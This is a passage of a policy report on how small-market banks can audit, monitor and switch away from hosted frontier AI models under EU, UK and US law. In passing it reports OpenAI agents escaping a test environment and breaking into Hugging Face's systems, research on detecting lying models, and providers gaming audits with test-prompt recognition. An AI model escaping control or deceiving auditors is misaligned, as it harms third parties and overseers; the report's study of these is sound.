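The UK has no equivalent of the Data Act. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market instead and published its final decision in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British market and fewer than one per cent of customers switched supplier each year. Technical barriers and data transfer fees made it harder to leave, and Microsoft's software licences put rival clouds at a disadvantage.

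The inquiry ended by recommending that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation that allows the authority to impose rules on a company's conduct. It did not order the companies to do anything, so customers that want to leave gained useful evidence from the inquiry but no new right.

### Who receives information under AI laws

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to firms that build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must describe, among other things, what the model can do, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, but developers may protect trade secrets. Ghana's directive goes much further by requiring an audit of training data.

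The bank in Dublin would probably qualify if it built its own drafting tool on Claude, because a company that develops a system for its own use can count as its provider under the Act. The bank could then complain to the European Commission's AI Office if Anthropic refused. A bank that only used a finished product would have to ask the product's vendor. The bank in Accra would probably not qualify either way, since the Act's definitions refer to systems that a company sells or puts to use in the EU.

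Incident reports go to public authorities.

| Law | What the company reports | Who receives it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The authority of the EU country where the incident happened | Normally 15 days at most |
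| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The state of New York | 72 hours |

The second row does not yet help anyone, because the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). These systems include tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so the rules might cover a tool that assesses sole traders, but not one that assesses companies.

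None of these laws requires the developer to send its report to a deployer abroad. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a customer that learned of an unreported incident could not sue under that law.

The incidents these laws cover also differ from those that worry a bank. SB 53 covers events such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a model that escapes its developer's control and causes a death. The AI Act's definition is wider and includes serious damage to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Probably neither law would cover an update that lowered the ratings of thousands of Ghanaian traders, or a 19-day outage in Accra. Ghana's one-hour rule covers a much broader range of problems, but the bank can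 enforce it only if the provider has signed the clause.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The bank in Accra can treat that report as a signal to rerun its old loan applications, but a smaller change to the safety filters or standing instructions would not trigger a report.

### What reaches a bank in Accra or Manila

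An independent bank in Accra or Manila can claim nothing under these laws. The Data Act's switching rules protect customers in the EU, and DORA's overseer sends its recommendations to the supplier and to European supervisors. DORA mentions customers outside its scope, which would include such a bank, but mainly to prevent a remedy for European banks from disrupting those customers' service. Before the overseer finalises a recommendation, the supplier may explain how it would affect them.

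A European bank's Manila branch is legally part of its parent, so the parent's DORA contract can cover it. A local competitor may use the same model without any of that contract's protections.

Independent banks can still benefit if a supplier changes its product for everyone. When AWS stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in March 2024, it offered the waiver worldwide and linked it to the Data Act. A supplier that improves its backup systems after a European inspection may also find it simpler to improve them everywhere. But it can limit an improvement to Europe if that is cheaper, and customers elsewhere would have no grounds for complaint.

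Published findings are more dependable, because a supplier cannot withhold them from one country. If the EU overseer announced that a supplier had rejected a recommendation, the Bank of Ghana could ask every bank that used the supplier what it was doing about the problem. But the overseer does not publish a notice if the supplier agrees to fix a problem, so outsiders may never hear about it. The Data Act also requires cloud companies to state on their websites which country's jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under, which a Ghanaian bank could use to assess political risk.

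Cooperation between supervisors could fill part of this gap. DORA allows the European authorities to make arrangements with supervisors elsewhere, and they signed one with the British regulators in January 2026, Business Quarter reported. They could sign another with the Bank of Ghana or the Philippine central bank, but are not required to. At present they would have little to share about Anthropic or OpenAI. If they designated those companies, a small central bank might learn more about the companies' models from European supervisors than from American ones.

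A bank could ask for a contractual right to a copy of any incident report the provider files under the reporting laws in California, New York or Brussels about a model the bank uses. The provider would send the copy on the day it files the report, with other customers' details removed. Because the provider would already have written the report, this would be much less burdensome than an inspection. It might still refuse, because a confidential report to a regulator could become evidence in a customer's lawsuit.

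## Audits that have been carried out

Customers have inspected large technology suppliers many times, but nearly all the known cases involve cloud services and office software. These cases show how long an inspection takes and what a customer can get from one. Inspections of frontier models are newer, and most are done by people other than customers.

### Pooled audits of cloud companies

In a pooled audit, several customers inspect one supplier together. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a not-for-profit association of regulated European financial firms, has inspected Amazon Web Services (AWS) every year since about 2019. AWS described the 2023 audit as the fifth. When the group audited Google Cloud in 2020, it had 39 members, all banks or insurers, according to Urbas (2021), who worked for Google Cloud.

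The 2024 audit of AWS ran from February to December. Auditors from the member firms did fieldwork at AWS sites in Europe and North America and assessed what they found against the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard list of security controls. They examined how AWS restricts its most powerful staff accounts, responds to security incidents, controls changes to its systems and supervises its suppliers. They also examined whether customers can move their data elsewhere, which is part of the exit right.

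AWS's account lists what the auditors examined, but not what they found, how many took part or what the audit cost. Members presumably received a full report, but outsiders learn only that the group's coordinators praised AWS for its cooperation, in a statement on AWS's own blog. AWS also does not name the services in scope, so it is unclear whether the auditors looked at Bedrock.

CCAG carried out the 2020 Google audit entirely online because of the pandemic. A remote audit would save a bank in Accra the cost of flights and hotels, but a remote auditor sees only the screens and documents that the supplier chooses to share.

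Members save money by agreeing on one scope, one method and a way to share costs, as Commerzbank staff explained in BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*. The supplier also benefits because it deals with one team instead of 39. A bank without its own cloud auditors might prefer a version that began in London. There the accounting firm Grant Thornton worked with the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, a City guild, to audit cloud companies for British and global banks (WCIT, 2025).

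European supervisors expect banks to exercise their audit rights, and the cloud companies want the whole European financial sector as customers. An audit pool in a small market would have less regulatory and commercial pressure behind it.

### The Dutch government and Microsoft

SLM Rijk, an office in the Dutch justice ministry, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations. It hired the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people whose data an organisation processes. *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (Privacy Company, 2018) presented the results that November. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch audit finds Microsoft Office leaks confidential data*, Office was sending diagnostic data to Microsoft without telling users, who could not switch off the collection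 or see what data was collected.

Microsoft had agreed to an improvement plan before the government published the findings. Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019) records that the company made the most urgent changes and that SLM Rijk tested them in June 2019. Microsoft and the government had also negotiated new privacy terms in May, six months after the first assessment. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) still found risks that July, and a year later its *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) identified six high risks in the browser and mobile versions. Microsoft promised to reduce these six risks.

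The government eventually obtained a contract that lets Microsoft process personal data for only three purposes and forbids profiling and advertising. It also obtained audit rights, which Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities* calls effective and which the consultancy has used for repeat inspections since 2019. At the time of that assessment, Privacy Company knew of no remaining high risks from diagnostic data, provided that administrators followed its advice, but some uses of Teams still carried a high risk. SLM Rijk also commissioned Privacy Company to carry out the government's first assessment of Google's G Suite Enterprise.

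A bank that rents a frontier model could not easily do the same. Few customers buy 300,000 units of a product. The assessors also had a copy of the software to examine, because the version of Office in the first assessment ran on the government's own computers. A hosted model runs on another company's computers, and the bank sees only the text it returns.

SLM Rijk has since assessed an AI product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Office. According to de Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, SLM Rijk and SURF, the purchasing cooperative for Dutch education and research, reported four high risks in December 2024. Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* says that a reassessment had found all four mitigated or reduced by May 2026. Both writers worked for Microsoft, so their summaries may be generous. The assessment is still the closest public example of a customer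 examining a product built on a frontier model. However, it concerned personal data, so a product could pass it and still give different answers after an update.

### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's institutions, opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. An EU court ruling on data transfers to the United States prompted the investigation, according to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of M365 infringes data protection rules* (2024). In its March 2024 decision, the EDPS found several infringements, some of which affected everything the Commission did with the software, according to ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use*.

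The EDPS ordered the Commission to stop unlawful data flows and renegotiate its contract by December 2024. Both the Commission and Microsoft appealed, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*, but made changes while the appeals were pending. The Commission specified which types of personal data the software processes and why, according to Ísland.is' *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). MLex's *Microsoft 365 data protection breaches remedied, EU privacy watchdog closes probe* (2025) also mentions new limits on transfers abroad. Wiewiórowski's *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (2025) notes that some of the changes went into the licensing agreement that EU institutions share.

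The EDPS announced in July 2025 that the European Commission had demonstrated compliance, four years and two months after the case began and 16 months after the decision. The case is somewhat encouraging for regulators in small countries, because orders addressed to a customer led Microsoft, a large American supplier, to change its contract. But that customer was the European Commission. If the Bank of Ghana gave the same order to a mid-sized bank, Microsoft could more easily give up the bank as a customer.

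### What an assurance report leaves out

Most customers never inspect their suppliers and rely on assurance reports instead. For a SOC 2 report, an auditor hired by the provider tests whether the provider's security controls worked over a stated period. For example, if the provider requires that departing employees lose their access within a day, the auditor might take a sample of people who left and check when each lost access. The reports are easy for customers to obtain, and AWS lets banks download its reports without asking anyone.

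A SOC 2 report can therefore give the bank in Accra reasonable evidence about who can read its applicants' accounts, but not about how the model rates them. The auditor may check that a manager approved each software change without checking how it affected the ratings.

The reports also cover only past periods. OpenAI's current report covers a period ending in June 2026, so it contains no direct evidence about a model released in November. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to the instructions, filters or routing around a model can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, a problem they call configuration drift.

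The ECB acknowledges in its *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (2025) that cloud services are hard to monitor and audit. It advises banks to assess a provider's disaster recovery plans and tests and not to rely only on the provider's certifications, according to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*. PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing* adds that the bank's own trained staff should carry out independent tests.

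According to the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025), AWS objected that requirements in the draft guide that go beyond DORA undermine consistent standards. The objection has some merit for a supplier that has to satisfy many supervisors. But the ECB's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to frontier models, because a backup system has a fairly clear test, which is whether the service comes back, and a credit assessment has no such test.

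### What an auditor of a model would need to see

An auditor who wanted to know how a model behaves, and whether it has changed, would need several kinds of evidence that a security audit does not normally collect.

| Evidence | What it could tell the bank in Accra | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model or the provider is misleading the auditor | Theft of the provider's most valuable asset |
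| Training records | Where the data came from and how the provider adapted the model | Trade secrets and possible copyright claims |
| Safety tests | Whether the provider tested the version that the bank uses | The tests may have nothing to do with lending |
| Logs | Which version drafted an assessment on a given day | Other customers' data |

Organisational records also matter because they show who approved a release and whether anyone objected. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds these the easiest to share. Leaked organisation charts and board minutes could embarrass a company, but they would not let anyone copy its model.

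Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their January 2026 view of when each level would be practical.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Practical when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, with some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
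| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including unannounced inspections of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

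At level 1, the cheapest kind of audit, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor would need to work at level 2 or higher to confirm that the model being examined is the one customers receive, which is the fact the bank most needs when a loan applicant disputes an assessment.

Some audit questions need less access to a model than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of the auditors, the number of queries each could make and how much of the target model it could see. In one experiment, the auditors estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model recommended 62 per cent of salaried applicants and 48 per cent of traders, the gap would be 14 percentage points. More queries and larger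 auditors improved the estimates more than access to the model's internals did.

Access was decisive in another experiment, where auditors had to detect whether a developer had answered a query honestly or substituted the model's response to a different input. In a third experiment, auditors had to tell when any of four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters was lying, and the first hidden layer the auditors could see made the crucial difference.

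The fairness and substitution experiments used small classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than a model that writes several pages about a business. Still, the results suggest that a bank can learn a good deal about unfair treatment of its own borrowers by sending the model many test cases, without the provider's help. The bank would probably need internal access to check whether the provider is serving the auditor the same model as everyone else.

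### Who has had access so far

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models before release. Developers grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Two months later, the American institute's independence came into question because officials had asked staff at CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A foreign bank has no say in what either institute tests and no right to the results.

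Providers have also begun to give private evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. This is far more access than any customer has, but it comes with conditions. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

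Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is a fair concern when the same few organisations work for several companies. But the information a company considers secret sometimes shows how risky its model is. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to be accommodating.

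OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's access as "scoped", though the team may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

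Outside investigators had much narrower access after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could pursue seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover it.

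Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for placing evaluators inside the company. For the same reason, a customer's annual visit would probably miss some of the most serious problems.

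These evaluators study dangers such as models that evade human control or speed up AI research. Their work can give a bank some reassurance, but they have no particular reason to test credit assessments for market traders in Kumasi.

There is no public record of a bank, hospital, ministry or other ordinary customer using its contract to inspect a frontier model provider. Some inspections may have gone unreported because contracts can require confidentiality. For example, OpenAI's data addendum makes audit findings confidential. Customers have more likely accepted assurance reports instead, as the contracts encourage them to.

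### Whether a small bank could use its right

Acting alone, the bank in Accra from the earlier example could hardly use an audit right to examine a model. A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, or 1.5 to 3 times the $200,000 the bank spends on the model each year. Even if the bank paid, Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts would not entitle it to the access such an audit requires. The bank could afford a short audit of how the provider protects the bank's data, which Anthropic's data addendum allows, but it could probably get most of the same information from a current SOC 2 report.

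A pool would make the cost manageable. If 20 Ghanaian banks shared a level 1 audit, each would pay $15,000 to $30,000. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost each of them $50,000, a quarter of what the example bank spends on the service. The provider's charges would be extra.

The banks would first need the provider's consent. CCAG is European, so they would have to form their own group or hire a firm as the London banks did. Anthropic's addendum gives each customer a separate right, and both sides must agree on the scope. A provider might welcome one audit in place of 20, or it might think that 20 small banks are unlikely to exercise their rights separately and that a pooled audit would only create work.

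A pool could check matters that are the same for all its members, such as how the provider approves a new version and whether it records which model ran on which day. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own borrowers.

The Bank of Ghana cannot order an inspection in San Francisco, but it could help banks pool their audits. It could write one audit scope, approve one auditor and accept the resulting report from every bank, much as it could publish a single addendum. The provider would then have a reason to cooperate, because one inspection would cover every bank.

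The Bank of Ghana could also ask to see audits that others have already carried out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could share unredacted reports with regulators in some cases, while the public sees a summary. Providers have no duty to show such a report to a foreign central bank, and might fear leaks. If they agreed, the Bank of Ghana would pay almost nothing for evidence that no Ghanaian bank could collect, but it would need someone on staff who could interpret it.

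A first pooled audit would be most likely to succeed if the banks requested little. They could ask for the dates when the provider changed the model behind each name they use, the record of who approved each change, and the tests the provider ran beforehand. An auditor could review these in a few weeks without access to the weights or another customer's data, and the banks could compare the dates with their own logs.

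## Experiments on detecting changes and replacing a model

A bank can save a model's answers and compare them with later ones without a contractual right to do so. It can also run its own work through a second model to find out what switching would involve. Researchers and a few companies have published trials of both methods.

### How a test for a changed model works

A language model picks each word partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. A tester therefore sends a fixed set of prompts many times and records how often each answer appears. Later, the tester sends the same prompts again and calculates whether the frequencies have changed by more than chance would explain.

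*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) made such tests very cheap by using prompts for which the model's two most likely next words are almost equally probable. Many interfaces let the customer set the randomness to zero, which should make the model always give its most likely word. On these few prompts, however, it sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the same one of the two words appears every time.

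Suppose the bank in Accra finds five such prompts, and the unchanged model answers each with "yes" or "no" equally often. The bank sends each prompt 50 times to build its reference, which takes 250 queries. Every day after that it sends each prompt ten times, or 50 queries in all, and raises an alarm if any prompt gets the same answer all ten times. The chance that an unchanged model does this by luck is:

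One prompt: 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2 per cent

Any of the five: 1 − (511/512)⁵, or about 1 per cent

At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent a day, the bank would get three or four false alarms a year. If it repeats the check after each alarm and acts only when the second check also fails, it would act on a false alarm about once in 30 years. An update that completely breaks even one tie will set off the alarm every time.

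In practice, prompts rarely split a model's answers exactly evenly. If the model said "yes" 90 per cent of the time, ten identical answers would occur by chance in about 35 per cent of checks, so the bank should discard prompts for which the model strongly favours one answer.

This check detects very small changes but does not show whether they matter to borrowers. To find that out, the bank has to rerun old loan applications. If the model originally rated half of 500 applications as good risks, and the bank accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it could treat a shift of more than about six percentage points as real. If only 100 of the applications came from market traders, the shift among traders would have to exceed about 14 points. With 1,000 traders' applications, the threshold would fall to about four points, but a small bank may not have that many on file. Using the same applications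 both times should lower these thresholds somewhat.

### Early evidence of changing models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one experiment they asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

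The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but in June it usually gave only a verdict, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also called almost every number composite, which was correct for half the list. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's mathematical ability, but it shows that a standard way of writing prompts had stopped working. A bank whose prompts relied on it would have had the same problem whether or not the model's ability had declined. OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names, so customers of its interface could at least tell them apart.

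Customers have less information when several companies run the same model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and a company that hosts one can save money by compressing it, or storing each weight with fewer digits. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent 25 prompts to such services about ten times each and compared the answers, position by position, with those from Meta's original weights. In simulations with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials.

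In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's service for one model) and found that 11 differed from Meta's original model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and some endpoints differed from the original as much as a different model would. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and other researchers can repeat the tests with the published code.

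### What newer tests can and cannot detect

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one near-tie on about three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly monitoring would have cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average.

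However, the study covered only inexpensive endpoints, and the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, so it may not work on the models that banks most want to monitor. Testers have a better option when a provider reveals the probability of each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used those probabilities to detect a single step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

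A dishonest company can make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes companies that use a cheaper model for a random share of requests, or recognise test prompts and use the advertised model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses the second tactic by using test prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. A bank can do this easily by using old loan applications, which look just like new ones.

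Honest companies also differ in their settings, which can cause false alarms. To avoid this, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, ran the advertised model themselves, adjusted for each company's randomness settings, then counted the answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a cheaper model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested.

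The test did much worse when the substitute was a close relative of the original model. In one setting, the previous release of the same Qwen model supplied a quarter of the answers, and the test detected this at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests. It also missed heavily compressed models when their answers were short. But it flagged one company in 79 to 99 per cent of audits because the company adds its own instructions to each request, which it documents openly.

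The bank in Accra could not use this method on Claude or GPT-6, because the method requires the model's weights. The bank can only compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones, so it cannot tell whether the first version it received was the one the provider advertised.

A bank that buys a model through an intermediary can also compare its answers with those of the same model bought directly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison for unofficial resellers of OpenAI's models. At one reseller, answers from the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically different from those of the official service. A bank could test a vendor's drafting tool the same way if the tool lets it send prompts unaltered. A match would apply only to the prompts the bank tried.

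### Anthropic's faults in August 2025

A provider may not know that its own service has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three infrastructure faults worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The other two faults, introduced in late August, sometimes made models produce words that should almost never appear, such as Thai words in an English answer.

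The effect of the faults depended heavily on how customers bought access to the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the first fault affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two did not reach cloud platforms.

Anthropic described two of the faults on its status page on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began and several days after deploying fixes. The notice, *Model output quality* (2025), mentions an investigation opened the week before, so attentive customers may have learned of the problem slightly earlier. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September.

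Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic relied heavily on user complaints to locate the faults.

A notification right would have helped less than it appears to. Anthropic's 48-hour deadline for notifying customers covers breaches of personal data, not worse answers. Ghana's directive requires notice before a significant change, but Anthropic did not know it had made one. A bank would need a clause that also covers unexplained declines in quality, with a deadline that starts from the first credible reports.

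The bank's own test would also have had difficulty detecting the fault. At the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, its 50 daily queries would have reached a faulty server less than once a day on average, and at the Bedrock peak about once every 11 days. In the worst hour of direct service, about eight of 50 queries would have reached a faulty server, enough for a well-designed test to detect.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes between 4 March and 16 April 2026 reduced the quality of Claude Code, its coding tool, and internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent. The changes did not affect the API, which gives customers direct access to the model. A bank whose programmers used Claude Code would therefore not have detected the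 decline by testing only the API.

### What happens when a company changes models

Companies that build on hosted models have to switch models regularly, even if they are satisfied with the one they use, because providers retire old models. Verint, which sells software for call centres, reports having to switch about every 12 months. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month.

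Eleven models passed Verint's checks on cost, privacy, bias and licensing. The company tested them on its own customer service questions and on public question sets. Three people graded 146 answers by hand, and the team used those grades to estimate how often an automated grader was wrong. This let the team compare many models without reading every answer. A small bank could copy this method.

| Replacement | Change in correct answers, own questions | Change in correct answers, public questions |
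|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 points | +8.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B, open-weight | +9.8 points | +6.4 points |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 points | +4.8 points |
| Amazon Nova Micro | −9.3 points | −1.3 points |

The changes are relative to Claude 3 Haiku. The samples were small, so the uncertainty is large. For example, the 90 per cent interval for Qwen3-32B on Verint's own questions runs from 4.2 to 16.2 points. Claude 3 Haiku was also an old and inexpensive model, so a bank that had to replace one of today's best models could not count on an improvement.

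The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. Qwen3-32B needed a few examples of the required format, and two of OpenAI's open-weight models were excluded because they could not follow it consistently. Attempts to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite did not clearly help, and an automatic tool from AWS lowered the model's accuracy on the public questions by about three points.

Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement. It was the cheapest finalist and, counting self-hosting, the only one Verint could offer in all four non-US regions it listed. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher but was available in only one of those regions. Availability may limit a small-market customer's choice more than quality does.

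*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports how changing models affected the prompts used by Tursio, a company whose software turns ordinary questions into database searches. Tursio built its product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k and tuned its prompts until they passed every test. The same prompts passed 98 per cent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. After a rewrite, they passed every test on GPT-4.1.

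Even a 2 per cent failure rate could matter to a lender. The newer models misread a column called "TIMES_LATE" as a date or time, for example. OpenAI had given a year's notice before retiring GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview, which Tursio had adopted as its replacement. Tursio faced these problems without changing provider.

Experiments with more models also give mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), reusing prompts tuned for one model on another lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4 per cent. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved the second model's play, 16 made it worse and two changed nothing. The average effect can therefore be small even when the effect for a particular pair of models is large, so the bank has to test the pair it plans to use.

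### Agents, fine-tuned models and costs

An agent, which carries out a series of steps with software tools, can be harder to move to another model than a single prompt is. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested the same written instructions on a large and a small model. Across 40 tasks, the large model's success rate was 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points higher, depending on the version of the instructions. This gap reflects the difference in strength between the models more than the difficulty of moving an agent, but a bank that falls back on a weaker model would face both.

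According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the software around an agent, its prompts and its tests all become fitted to one model's behaviour, so some teams keep several models running. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the code of eleven coding agents. Those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use their own company's interface, while the independent OpenCode has about 1,400 lines of code just to handle differences between vendors. A bank that expects to switch providers should choose software that already supports several.

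None of these trials replaced a fine-tuned model, meaning one that a customer has trained further on its own examples. The bank could keep the examples and use them to train a replacement, but it would have to pay for the training again and retest the result.

Switching providers during a long conversation adds a smaller expense. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, and a new provider has nothing stored. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), sending a history of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to a new provider cost about 25 times as much as continuing with the old one. The expense came from losing the stored copy, since sending the history afresh to the old provider would have cost even more. This expense would matter for an agent that works on one case for days, but hardly at all for a bank that sends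 each loan application separately.

Staff time is probably the largest cost, but there are few public figures for it. If a loan officer in Accra needed 15 minutes to compare the old and new drafts for one application, 500 applications would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. The bank would then need the central bank's approval, which could easily take longer than the technical work.

### A second American provider or an open-weight model

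The bank could prepare a fallback with another American provider, or it could run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines.

| | Second American provider | Open-weight model on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | At or near the frontier | Some months behind |
| **Changes to the model** | The provider decides | The bank decides |
| **Foreign government orders** | One American order could stop both providers | An order could block new versions or chips, but not switch off an installed copy |
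| **Work for the bank** | Testing and a second contract | Testing, hardware and specialist staff |

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six months on public ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' relative capabilities.

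A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. But a bank doesn't need the best model to summarise a shopkeeper's accounts. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models commercially successful.

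Both come from Chinese companies, as do the other leading open-weight models. A bank that adopts one reduces its dependence on the United States but comes to rely on a Chinese developer for improvements. This dependence is weaker because the developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy the bank already has. But the developer can stop publishing new models, and Alibaba already offers some, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a hosted service. The bank would also have to check the model for security flaws and political bias, and would still need imported chips.

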